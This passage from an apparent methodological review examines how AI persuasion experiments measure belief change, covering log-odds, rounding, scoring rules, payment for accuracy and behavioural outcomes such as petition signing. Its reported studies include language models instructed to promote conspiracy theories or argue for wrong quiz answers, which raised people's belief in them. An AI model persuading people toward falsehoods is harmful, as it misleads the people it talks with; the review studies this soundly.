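| 80% to 60% | 4 | 1.5 | 0.375 | −0.98 |
| 99% to 95% | 99 | 19 | 0.19 | −1.65 |
| 99% to 79% | 99 | 3.8 | 0.04 | −3.27 |

A fall from 99% to 95% takes considerably stronger evidence than a fall from 80% to 60%, even though it is only 4 points rather than 20. A fall from 99% to 79% takes far stronger evidence still.

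#### Choosing between points and log-odds

Percentage points are the better unit for the practical consequences of a changed belief. Suppose a lower speed limit would prevent ten injuries a year if it works and none if it doesn't. If a council's confidence that it will work falls from 80% to 60%, the number of injuries it expects to prevent each year falls from eight to six. A fall from 99% to 95% reduces that number only from 9.9 to 9.5, so it will probably matter much less to the council's decision, however much evidence it took.

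The change in log-odds measures how strong the evidence would have to be to justify a coherent person's change in belief. It doesn't show that the participant received evidence that strong, since she might have lowered her rating out of politeness or because she misread the slider.

The choice affects how to interpret Costello and colleagues' finding that the number of points by which debunking lowered belief did not clearly depend on people's starting belief. A fall from 65 to 50 multiplies the odds by 0.54, while a fall from 95 to 80 multiplies them by 0.21. If the ratings were credences, the firmest believers would have responded as though they had seen much stronger evidence than the others had. It seems at least as likely that many people used 95 to mean "very sure", without having odds of 19 to 1 in mind.

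#### Answers of 0 and 100

An answer of 100% implies infinite odds, which no finite evidence can reduce under Bayes' rule. Participants who answer 100% before a conversation sometimes give lower answers afterward, so either they didn't mean the number literally or they don't follow the rule.

Researchers often replace 100 with a number slightly below it so that they can calculate log-odds, but the result depends heavily on the replacement. For someone who goes from 100 to 90, the change in log-odds is −3.1 if 100 is replaced with 99.5, −2.4 with 99, and −1.5 with 97.5. A few such people could determine a group's average. It is safer to use points for the main result and also report log-odds with several replacement values. Researchers can also treat 100 as a range. If a person rounds to the nearest five, her 100 covers everything from 97.5 upward, so a fall to exactly 90 is a change of at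 least 1.5 in log-odds, with no upper limit. The same methods work for 0.

### Percentages before and after an AI's answer

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 Americans gave probabilities before and after reading an AI's messages. They read one message about each claim rather than having a conversation. Each person used a slider from 0% to 100% to rate how likely each of 12 factual claims was to be true and how much they agreed with each of 12 opinions.

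On factual claims, answers moved toward the AI's position by an average of 15.4 points. The AI was always right in this task, and the share of claims that participants placed on the correct side of 50 rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On opinions, answers moved by 10.9 points. The first figure is a change in probability and the second a change in agreement, so the difference between them is weak evidence that factual beliefs are easier to change than opinions. The study also had no control group, because every claim came with an AI message.

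The wording of the message also affected how far answers moved. They moved by 10.6 points when the AI hedged, 15.6 when its tone was neutral, and 13.2 when it sounded very confident.

The researchers blocked the slider at 50 to make people take a side. This stops participants from using the midpoint to say "no idea", but those who have no idea must pick a side arbitrarily, and those who think the chances are exactly even can't say so. Blocking the midpoint also makes small movements look important, because the researchers counted any crossing of it as a switch of belief. A participant who went from 49% to 51% counted as having switched, although this multiplies the odds by only 1.08.

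### How people use a percentage scale

Economists and psychologists have studied such answers for decades, mostly in surveys about health and money. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) analysed answers from 2002 to 2014 in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of older Americans. The table shows the percentage of each kind of answer to four of the survey's questions.

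| What is the chance that … | 50 | 0 or 100 | Another multiple of 5 | Any other number | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| you will live to 75 or more? | 21.9 | 20.4 | 52.4 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| mutual funds will rise by next year? | 24.7 | 9.3 | 49.3 | 0.9 | 15.7 |
| you will move to a nursing home? | 12.0 | 42.6 | 37.0 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| you will have medical costs above $8,000 next year? | 7.9 | 26.0 | 58.1 | 7.1 | 0.9 |

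Nearly everyone rounds the probabilities they report. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the opposite. This is sensible if people care about evidence, because going from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by more than five, while going from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.17. Respondents also chose 25 and 75 more often than other numbers ending in five. The truth slider in the conspiracy experiments has labels at both points, which may attract even more answers to them.

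Giustinelli and colleagues recommend treating each answer as a range whose width depends on how the same person answers other questions. If someone uses only multiples of ten in the middle of the scale, her answer of 60 could mean anything from 55 to 65. The method suits a survey that collected about 107 answers per person, but the one or two questions in an AI persuasion experiment are too few to identify each person's rounding habits.

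#### What people mean by 50

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) investigated why so many people answered 50 when surveys asked about unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. The excess appeared when people had to supply their own number and vanished when researchers showed them a scale with explicit options. Apparently some people used "fifty-fifty" to mean that they had no idea. In *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002) looked for ways to redistribute the excess 50s. Comparisons of the two formats suggested that people who say 50 to mean they have no idea might choose almost any number when shown a scale.

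Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, later tested this explanation more directly. They asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, then asked whether their answer was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know. When people said they didn't know, their answers were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, and so contained less information about risk.

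Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, identified uninformative answers without asking people to explain them. In an American survey, respondents first gave the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment might be worth a year later. Someone who said $600 and $1,100, for example, was then asked for the percent chance that it would be worth more than $500. That chance should be near 100, so an answer of 50 is inconsistent with the earlier answers. By this test, at least 65% of the 50s were uninformative. But 50s made up at most 70% of the uninformative answers, so discarding them would leave many others in the data.

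Answers of 50 that mean "I don't know" matter in the conspiracy experiments, which admit people who start at exactly 50. Someone who answers 50 because she has no idea, and 20 after the conversation, has formed a view rather than given one up. Researchers could identify these people with a follow-up question that the Health and Retirement Study used in 2008. The study asked respondents who had answered 50 about the stock market whether they thought a rise and a fall were equally likely or were unsure.

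#### Small probabilities

People also use the lower end of the scale loosely. *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2* asked about the risk of a future infection both with a list of categories and with a percentage slider. People who chose the category "no risk" gave a median answer of 12.5% on the slider. Some people have trouble comparing chances. In *Baseline risk and marginal willingness to pay for health risk reduction*, 11% of parents at first gave the wrong answer when asked which of two drivers was less likely to have an accident, one with a 33 in 100 chance or one with a 1 in 100 chance.

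The slider can be too coarse for small probabilities. If it moves in whole percentage points, a person who thinks the chance is 1 in 10,000 must choose either 0% or 1%, which is 100 times their estimate.

### Formats that help

The easiest improvement is to show people a scale. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared open questions with two visual scales: a line on which people mark their answer, and a "magnifier" version that enlarges part of the line. Both scales reduced answers of 0, 50 and 100, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers, and the answers seemed slightly more valid. Most AI persuasion experiments already use sliders, so their data probably contain fewer meaningless 50s than surveys with open questions, unless a label such as "uncertain" leads people to choose the middle.

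Natural frequencies express a chance as a number of cases, such as 7 in 100. After a short tutorial, the parents in the study of health risks showed their estimates by recolouring squares in a grid of 100. This format would suit Ruth's question: "Out of 100 towns like yours that lower the limit, how many would have fewer injuries?" It doesn't suit Owen's question about whether the moon landings were staged, because there is no set of 100 similar cases to count.

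A separate "don't know" button would keep some empty answers out of the data, but *Re-Evaluating the Appropriateness of the "Don't Know" Response Option* describes how it can hide partial knowledge, since people who could rule out some possibilities may press it anyway. Asking for a range loses less information. Gouret discusses a proposal by Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari to let people answer with an interval such as "between 40 and 70%". After a good conversation, the interval might narrow even if its centre stayed the same, which would express greater certainty in units of probability.

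For quantities, researchers can ask about several thresholds, as the investment survey did, and subtract neighbouring answers to get a probability for each interval, or bin. Suppose Ruth initially thinks there is a 65% chance that injuries will fall at all, a 45% chance that they will fall by more than a tenth, and a 30% chance that they will fall by more than a fifth. After the conversation, her answers are 65%, 20% and 5%. Her probability for a fall of up to a tenth has risen from 20% to 45%, and her probability for a fall of more than a fifth has dropped from 30% to 5%. The model has persuaded her that any benefit would probably be small. A single question about whether injuries will fall would not have revealed this change, because her answer to it stayed at 65%.

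## Paying participants for accurate answers

A participant in an ordinary survey loses nothing by giving a wrong answer. Ruth may hurry and leave the slider at 60 when she would have chosen 80 after a moment's thought. Owen may rate "NASA staged the moon landings" at 80 out of loyalty to people who share his distrust of the government, although he privately thinks it about as likely as not. Researchers pay for accuracy in the hope that Ruth will think longer and Owen will report what he believes.

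*Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) cites several laboratory studies in which participants gave better answers when paid for accuracy, and in which incentive-compatible payments worked better than other kinds. But its own experiments show how a payment formula that is correct in theory can still distort answers.

### Why the formula uses squares

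Suppose a researcher offers Ruth up to £1 for her probability that injuries fell in a particular town. The simplest scheme would pay her a penny for each percentage point she gave to the outcome that turned out to be true. If she is 80% sure that injuries fell, an honest answer earns 80p with probability 0.8 and 20p with probability 0.2, which averages 68p. But an answer of 100% earns £1 with probability 0.8, which averages 80p, so the scheme rewards her for exaggerating her confidence.

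The quadratic scoring rule solves this by subtracting the square of the error. If Ruth reports a probability q, she receives 1 − (1 − q)² pounds if the claim is true and 1 − q² pounds if it is false. When her real credence is p, her expected pay is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Ruth's answer affects only the last term, (q − p)². This term is zero when she reports her real credence, and any other answer reduces her expected pay. The rule is therefore incentive-compatible, at least for someone who cares only about her average earnings. The table shows her expected pay if her credence is 80%.

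| Answer | Pay if true | Pay if false | Expected pay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100p | 0p | 80p | 4p |
| 90% | 99p | 19p | 83p | 1p |
| 80% | 96p | 36p | 84p | – |
| 70% | 91p | 51p | 83p | 1p |
| 50% | 75p | 75p | 75p | 9p |

Because the loss is the square of the error, participants lose very little money for small errors. Many effects in AI persuasion experiments are around ten percentage points. If a participant's credence has fallen from 80% to 70%, but she repeats her first answer to seem consistent, she loses an average of one penny on a £1 stake. On a £10 stake she would lose 10p, which is still not much of a reason to reconsider.

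The rule also gives people who dislike risk a reason to answer closer to 50% than they believe. An answer of 50% guarantees Ruth 75p, while her honest answer of 80% could leave her with 36p. If she valued money by its square root, so that each extra penny mattered less than the one before, her best answer would be about 74%.

### Paying in chances of a prize

In *The Binarized Scoring Rule* (2013), Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui propose paying participants in chances of winning a fixed prize instead of in money. A computer draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the participant wins the prize if the squared error of her answer is smaller than that number. Her chance of winning is then 1 − (1 − q)² if the claim is true and 1 − q² if it is false. These are the same formulas as before, so answering honestly gives her the best overall chance of winning. Because she either wins the prize or doesn't,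 her attitude to risk no longer affects which answer is best for her.

Danz and colleagues tested whether people respond to the rule as the theory predicts. They told students at the University of Pittsburgh the probability that a computer had selected a red urn, such as eight in ten, and asked them to report it, so an accurate answer needed no judgement. All participants learned that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning the $8 prize. About 60 people took part in each version of the experiment, and the versions differed in what else participants learned about the rule.

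| Information about the rule | Wrong answers when the chance was 50% | Wrong answers at other chances |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description | 19.6% | 27.8% |
| A description, the exact chances of winning and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| A description and the exact chances of winning | 24.6% | 52.8% |

People who saw the exact chances of winning gave more wrong answers, and those answers tended to lie between the truth and 50%. Shading an answer this way can look attractive because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. If the chance of red is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red, and raises it from 36% to 51% if it is blue. But red is four times as likely as blue, so reporting 70% lowers the overall chance of winning. The calculator did this weighting for participants and reduced the errors, so part of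 the problem was arithmetic.

Confusion about beliefs can't be the whole explanation. In another version, 162 people chose directly between pairs of lottery tickets with the same chances of winning as before, and nobody asked them for a belief. Most still failed to choose the pair with the best overall chance. The quadratic rule had a similar problem, because explaining its payments in full raised wrong answers from 25.6% to 39.2% when the chance was not 50%.

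In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data and confirmed the pull towards the centre. Their work checks the original analysis but doesn't show that the result would recur with new participants.

Shading matters for persuasion research because it makes measured changes in belief smaller than the true changes. Danz and colleagues estimated that answers moved about 29% of the way to the centre when the true chance was 20% or 80%, and 15% of the way when it was 30% or 70%. If participants in a debunking experiment did the same, a true fall from 80% to 70% would be recorded as a fall from about 71% to 67%, which is less than half the true effect.

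Danz and colleagues also looked for this shrinkage in a study of confidence. Men rated their chances of winning an arithmetic tournament higher than women did, after allowing for performance. The gap was 15 points when participants saw no numbers about the payment rule and 4 points when they did. That fits the theory, but each version had only about 70 people, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

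One practical option is to tell participants that accuracy pays best and give the formula only to those who ask. Only one of the 60 people in the version with no further information asked. Danz and colleagues are uneasy about this solution because the incentives themselves are supposed to make people answer truthfully. They suggest asking simpler questions with larger differences in reward between answers. A researcher could ask Ruth only whether injuries fell, and pay her £1 if she is right. If she is 80% confident in one answer, choosing the other would cost her an average of 60p, compared with one penny for a ten-point misreport under the quadratic rule. But she would give the same answer at 60% as at 95%, so the researcher would miss most of a conversation's effect on her confidence.

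### Claims whose answer people dispute

Payment for accuracy runs into a deeper difficulty with conspiracy theories:

1. To pay for an answer, the researcher has to decide whether the claim is true.
2. For a disputed claim, that decision rests on some source, such as official records or the work of historians.
3. A person who believes in a cover-up expects the source to deny the claim even if it is true.
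4. He therefore earns the most by reporting how likely the source is to confirm the claim, whatever he believes about the claim itself.

Suppose Owen is 80% sure that NASA staged the moon landings, but sees only a 4% chance that a researcher will ever mark the claim as true. Under the quadratic rule with a £1 stake, he maximises his expected payment by answering 4%. Answering 80% would cost him 58p on average, because the two answers differ by 0.76, and 0.76 squared is about 0.58. The rule therefore penalises him heavily for revealing an unpopular belief, whereas shading an honest answer by ten points would cost him only about 1p on a question where he expects the marking to match his belief.

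This could hide persuasion almost completely. If a conversation lowered Owen's belief from 80% to 40%, he might answer about 4% before it and 2% after it. When the source used to score answers hasn't reached a conclusion yet, the paid answer can even move in the opposite direction from the belief. For example, Owen might be 80% sure that his council hid crash records when an official inquiry is about to report. If he thinks the inquiry would admit a real cover-up only one time in ten, and would never report one that hadn't happened, his best answer is 8%. An AI then persuades him that a cover-up is only 50% likely, but that the inquiry would admit a real one six times in ten. His best answer is now 30%, which is 22 points higher, although his belief has fallen by 30 points.

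The argument doesn't apply to everyone. Some believers trust historians on other matters and expect the evidence to prove their belief right, and some would give up 58p to make a point. But when a participant paid for accuracy gives a low answer, the researcher can't tell whether the participant has stopped believing the claim or has correctly guessed how the researcher will score it.

#### Facts that both sides would accept

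A researcher can choose questions that believers and sceptics would settle by the same evidence. Owen might accept a photograph as settling whether the Apollo flag hung from a rod, but he could concede that sort of detail and still believe the theory.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; cited in other papers as Schoenegger and colleagues) included conspiracy theories in a quiz with bonuses for accuracy. Of the 12 theories in the second experiment, six were false, such as the staged moon landings, and six were true, such as the CIA's tests of LSD on people who didn't know they were taking it. Participants therefore couldn't score well by calling every theory false. But someone who knew which theories academics accept could still give the expected answers without agreeing with them.

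#### Forecasts

Nobody can look up the answer to a question about the future, and no authority has yet committed itself to one. In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues asked questions such as whether the American stock market would be higher in two weeks, and scored the answers once the outcomes were known. This method works well for beliefs that are forecasts, such as Ruth's belief about next year's injuries.

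Paying for accurate forecasts works less well for beliefs about the past, because the researcher needs a future event that is more likely if the theory is true than if it is false. Suppose Owen thinks the chance that a former NASA employee will confess this year to faking the Moon landings is 30% if they were staged and 10% if they weren't. If a conversation lowers his belief that they were staged from 80% to 50%, his forecast of a confession should fall from 26% to 20%, which is only six points for a 30-point change in belief. Researchers can't use this method at all for a theory that implies the secret will never come out.

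#### Bets

A researcher could offer Owen a ticket worth £1 if the claim is true and ask for the lowest price at which he would sell it. If he is 80% sure the ticket will pay, and risk doesn't bother him, he should ask for 80p. Somebody still has to decide whether the claim is true, so if Owen expects a hostile judge, he will sell for 4p. The advantage of a bet is that he can help choose the judge in advance. If he rejects every judge the researcher proposes, the researcher at least learns that an accuracy payment would not measure his belief.

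#### Other people's answers

Paying people to match the majority avoids the need for a judge, but it rewards them for guessing what others will say. In 2004, the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed an alternative, the Bayesian truth serum. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how many others will choose it. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than people predicted.

If 30% of participants say the landings were staged and the typical prediction was 20%, that answer scores the logarithm of 0.3/0.2, or about 0.41. The opposite answer scores the logarithm of 0.7/0.8, or about −0.13. The method assumes that people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. Each participant therefore has reason to think that the group will underestimate how common his own true answer is.

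This method rewards honesty only if participants expect others to be honest and draw similar conclusions about the population from the same evidence. Either assumption could fail when half the participants have just talked to an AI that told them how few people believe the theory. The formula is also too complicated for most participants to check, so they have to take the researcher's word that honest answers earn more.

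### Opinions have no correct answer

Accuracy payments don't work for attitudes, such as Ruth's view of the 20-mile limit, because attitudes are neither true nor false. Even if she knew how many injuries a lower limit would prevent, she could still think that preventing them didn't justify slower journeys.

Two related questions do have correct answers, so the researcher could pay Ruth for accurately predicting next year's injuries or the share of the public that supports the limit. Her predictions might explain her opinion, but an AI could change both of them without changing her opinion. The Bayesian truth serum can in principle apply to opinions, since it doesn't need a correct answer. Under the assumptions above, it would reward Ruth for reporting her opinion honestly.

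### Loyalty and the partisan gap

In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. Political scientists have paid respondents for accurate answers to find out whether respondents believe the answers they give.

John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues found in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015) that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between the parties' answers. Paying people to admit that they didn't know reduced it further. In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna also found that payment narrowed the gap in answers about the economy. Apparently many partisans had been answering to support their side or guessing in its favour.

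In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), however, Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar found that substantial partisan differences remained among paid participants. Those who could look for information tended to choose sources friendly to their own party. This suggests that many of the remaining errors are sincere.

The narrowing has two possible explanations. A Republican who changes his answer for money may have known the truth all along, or he may still distrust the official statistics and be giving the answer he expects the researchers to count as correct. Payments for "don't know" help distinguish these cases, because a person who takes them gives up the chance to guess the researchers' answer.

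Loyalty affects an estimate of persuasion only if the conversation changes how much loyalty people express. Suppose Owen's real belief is 65, and he adds 15 points out of loyalty. If a conversation lowers his belief to 50 and he still adds 15, his answer falls from 80 to 65, which matches the 15-point drop in his belief. But if the conversation only embarrasses him into dropping the extra 15 points, his answer also falls from 80 to 65, although his belief hasn't changed. Paying a randomly chosen half of the participants for accuracy would help distinguish these two cases, provided that people who believe the claim would accept the answer used to determine payment.

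### When researchers pay for both the pre-test and the post-test

A participant who is paid for both answers can use one to hedge the other. Suppose Ruth answers 80% before a conversation that doesn't affect her belief, and each answer has a £1 stake. If she answers 80% again, she will earn £1.92 in total if the claim is true and 72p if it is false. If she answers 50% the second time, she will earn £1.71 if it is true and £1.11 if it is false. This costs her an average of 9p but halves the difference between the two possible payments. To the researcher, it looks as though the AI lowered her belief by 30 points.

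A control group reveals this kind of hedging, since its members have the same temptation. But subtracting the control group's change doesn't fully correct for it, because people the AI has persuaded have different second answers in mind and so may hedge by a different amount.

The standard remedy is to choose one answer at random at the end and pay only for that one. Ruth then can't earn money from both answers, so lowering the second no longer protects her against an error in the first. Danz and colleagues used a version of this method. They collected three successive answers in each of ten rounds and paid for one of the three in two of the rounds. But when there are two answers, random payment halves the expected loss from a misreport. A ten-point error on a £1 stake then costs half a penny on average, unless the researcher doubles the stake. Random payment also doesn't stop people from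 moving a single answer towards 50%.

Researchers also need to withhold the results until the end. Telling Ruth after the pre-test whether she was right would give away the answer, and even telling her what she could have earned may change how she responds. In another version of Danz and colleagues' experiment, students initially saw no numbers about the payment rule but saw their chances of winning after each round. Wrong answers rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

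Participants who are paid for accurate answers may look them up. Liu and colleagues prohibited web searches and AI tools, gave people at most three minutes per question, and asked afterwards whether they had used outside help. Participants also couldn't look up the answers to the forecasting questions, because those answers didn't exist yet.

#### Payment and reliance on the AI

Payment may also change the effect of the conversation. If Ruth knows nothing about a town's accident figures and thinks the AI has probably read them, she can earn more by following its advice. Without payment, she might stay near her first answer because she has no reason to care. Payment could also make her change her answer less, because she checks the AI's arguments more carefully.

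The quiz by Liu and colleagues shows that paid participants don't simply follow their partner's advice. They knew their partner might be unhelpful, and it argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Some stayed at least 80% confident of the correct answer while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued against it. After this happened, participants followed Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. There was no similar drop for human persuaders. The comparison is exploratory, and the participants who stayed confident may have been better informed to begin with.

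Since every quiz taker could earn a bonus, the experiment can't show whether payment increased or reduced reliance on the AI. That would require assigning payment and conversation type independently, creating four groups, and comparing the persuasive effect with and without payment. Detecting a difference between two effects takes about four times as many participants as detecting an overall effect of the same size, which may be why researchers seldom use this design.

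### Paying the persuader

When a paper compares an AI with "incentivized humans", the incentive may be for the persuaders. Paying them makes the comparison fairer, because an AI could easily look impressive next to someone who isn't trying, but it doesn't make the other participants' answers more accurate.

In Walter (2025), *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, only the human persuaders could earn a bonus. Johannes Walter, an economist at the research institute ZEW in Mannheim, asked Americans to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the country should admit fewer immigrants. They then read a text, talked with GPT-4o, or talked with another participant who held the opposite view. Walter told the human persuaders to move their partners towards the middle of the scale without lying or revealing this aim, and promised them $1 if their partner's opinion changed.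 He couldn't pay the partners for accuracy, because the question asked for their opinion on a policy, which has no correct answer.

The abstract reports that all three methods reduced polarization by about ten percentage points and did not differ significantly. Within each group, the fall in average distance from the middle was significant for the text (p < 0.001) and the AI (p = 0.016) but not for the human persuaders (p = 0.143). This is weak evidence that the human persuaders were less effective, because the direct comparisons found no significant difference.

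A more serious problem with reading these falls as effects is that regression to the mean probably accounts for part of each one, since Walter excluded everyone who chose the midpoint at first and this experiment had no control conversation. The $1 bonus can't correct for that, and it may add a complication, because a persuader earns the dollar whether the partner is convinced or just polite.

Liu and colleagues paid both quiz takers and persuaders for doing well. In their first experiment, 1,242 Americans took part as either quiz takers or persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers each, and for each question the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The 50 most successful human persuaders won £10 each, as did the 50 most accurate quiz takers who had a persuader and the 25 most accurate who worked alone. The table shows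 the share of correct answers.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Participants answered each question only once, with no pre-test, so this group serves as the baseline. When Claude argued for the correct answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time, but most would have chosen it anyway.

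The persuader wasn't the only difference between the groups. Solo participants could move on after 20 seconds, while those with a persuader had to wait two minutes, so some of the improvement under truthful persuasion may come from extra time to think. Extra time can't explain why accuracy fell when the persuader argued for the wrong answer. Solo participants were also about twice as likely to win a bonus (25 of 180, compared with 50 of about 700), though this matters only if they knew the odds.

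The bonuses rewarded correct choices, which gave quiz takers a reason to pick the answer they thought more likely. Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but their pay didn't depend on that rating, so the bonuses don't ensure that the ratings are accurate. Average confidence was 78.9% with Claude, 75.3% with a human and 66.5% alone.

The human benchmark was also less demanding than "incentivized" may suggest. Fifty prizes of £10 among 354 persuaders average about £1.40 each. Human persuaders wrote about 14 words per question and Claude about 70, and no bonus would have let people type five times as fast in a three-minute chat. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that comparisons between AI and people vary widely and that context explains much of the variation. That context includes persuaders' pay, their expertise and the time they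 have to write.

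## Behaviour and stated intentions as outcomes

Ruth can tell a researcher that she would probably sign a petition for a 20-mile limit without having to do anything more. If the petition then appears on her screen, signing it takes a minute and gives a campaign group her name and email address. Researchers measure acts like this partly because people who answer only to be agreeable may stop when agreeing takes effort or means sharing personal details.

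The table orders the outcomes in this literature roughly by how much a participant has to give up. The order varies between people, since some would rather lose a pound than give out an email address.

| Outcome | Example | Cost to the participant | Can researchers also measure it before the conversation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Rating how likely she is to sign | None | Yes |
| Hypothetical decision | Approving or rejecting a budget for an invented city | A little thought | Yes |
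| Unpublished post | Writing a post and rating how likely she is to share it | Some writing, but no audience | Yes |
| Effort | Clicking up to 100 times to raise money | A few dull minutes | Not easily |
| Money | Giving away part of a bonus | Pence or pounds | Not easily |
| Signature | Entering her real name on a petition | Privacy, and later emails | No |

### The price of measuring an act only once

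Measuring acts such as signing a petition only after the conversation makes the estimate less precise. Suppose 30% of a control group signs. The standard deviation of this yes-or-no outcome is about 46 percentage points, so an experiment needs about 3,700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point rise in signing. The *Levers* experiments, which had a pre-test, would need about 450 per group for the same chance of detecting a three-point change on their sliders.

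Researchers can recover some precision by asking a related question beforehand, such as how strongly the participant supports the petition. If that rating correlates with signing at 0.4, adjusting for it reduces the number of participants needed by 16%, to about 3,100. A pre-test of the same outcome usually reduces the number much more.

### Intentions and hypothetical decisions

In Costello, Pennycook and Rand's 2024 conspiracy study, participants said they were more willing to argue against other believers after the debunking conversation. This is slightly stronger evidence of a changed belief than a lower rating, because somebody who has conceded only a detail has little reason to dispute the theory with others. But a participant could state this intention without ever meeting another believer, and one who wants to please the researchers can adjust this answer as easily as a truth rating.

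A hypothetical decision at least requires people to choose. Yazan and colleagues asked participants in an experiment about an invented city's flood barrier to approve or reject the experts' budget before and after the chat. They call this a stated decision, not an observed action. The assistant never recommended a choice, but it argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, so the researchers counted a switch from approval to rejection as following its advice. More than half of those who first approved the budget later rejected it, while 9.5% of those who first rejected it later approved it. Every participant talked with an assistant that opposed the experts, so the experiment can't establish how many would have switched after an unrelated chat. Random changes of mind seem unlikely to produce such a large difference, though.

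A yes-or-no decision can miss small changes. Yazan and colleagues suggest this as one reason why the assistant's style affected confidence but had no detectable effect on decisions, because a shift of a few points may be too small to turn approval into rejection. The experiment was also too small to settle whether style affected decisions. About 70 people per version had first approved the budget, so a comparison of two versions had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference in switching rates only if that difference was 23 percentage points or more.

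### Posts that nobody publishes

A change in private belief in a conspiracy theory may have little effect on what others read, because the theory can spread only if people pass it on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,272 Americans to write a social media post about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of, and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. Participants then talked with one of four models instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Afterwards they wrote and rated another post. For ethical reasons nobody published the posts, which also allowed the researchers to take the measurement twice.

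Five language models scored each post from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and the researchers used the median score. They subtracted 50 from it and multiplied the result by the stated chance of sharing. A post that scores 80 and has a 40% chance of being shared therefore counts as 30 × 0.4 = 12, while a post that scores 90 but has a 10% chance counts as only 4. One researcher coded 150 posts by hand and agreed with the models on which side the post took for 87% of them.

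The next table shows the results for the three models that usually followed the instruction to promote the theory. The last column counts people who wrote a post supporting the theory and rated their chance of sharing it above 50.

| Model | Change in belief after arguing for the theory | Change in belief after arguing against it | Change in share willing to post in favour, after arguing for it |
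|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | +8.8 percentage points (p = 0.057) |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | +8.5 percentage points (p = 0.061) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | +4.1 percentage points (p = 0.66) |

Arguing for a theory changed beliefs about as much as arguing against it, but had much less effect on people's willingness to post about it. Across all four models, the debunking conversation lowered the share of people willing to post in favour of their theory by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share willing to post against it by 22.2 points.

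Costello and colleagues report that debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did in conversations where the model followed its instructions. The ratio in the full sample was 28, which is misleading on its own because the fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, leaving the average effect of promotion close to zero.

People may be more careful in public than in private, since spreading a falsehood can damage their reputation. They may also be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would spread a conspiracy theory. This embarrassment would reduce favourable posts after a conversation promoting the theory and add to their decline after one debunking it. Costello and colleagues reply that a wish to please should affect beliefs and posts equally, yet only the posts showed the asymmetry. This is stronger evidence against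 a general wish to please than against embarrassment about posting in particular.

Changes in belief and changes in posting were moderately correlated across people, at 0.41 after promotion and 0.34 after debunking. The asymmetry was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. A draft post therefore reflects more than belief, probably including what the writer thinks is acceptable to say.

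### Signatures, gifts and clicks

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are the largest test of whether AI can get people to act. The two experiments included 17,950 responses from 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom, 8,000 in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Each used eight real petitions, six of which appeared in both. Topics included voting reform, facial recognition, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs.

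Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then talked with a model for an average of seven minutes and gave both ratings again. About a fifth of them had a control conversation on a subject such as recycling or antibiotics.

The software next asked participants whether they wanted to sign. The researchers counted only those who completed a form on a separate website, which required a name, an email address and agreement to receive updates from the organisation. This excludes people who said yes to be polite and then closed the page.

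The first experiment measured three more behaviours. Participants received a random bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4 and could give any part of it to the organisation. They could also click on the screen up to 100 times, earning the organisation 3p per click. Finally, they could let the organisation keep the money they had raised or switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. In the second experiment, participants chose whether 25p went to the organisation, to GiveWell or to neither.

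| Outcome | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points | +19.7 percentage points |
| Share of the bonus given away | +4.9 percentage points, or about 8p | – |
| Clicks | +2.3 | – |
| Leaving the money with the organisation | +11.3 percentage points | – |
| Directing 25p to the organisation | – | +6.1 percentage points |

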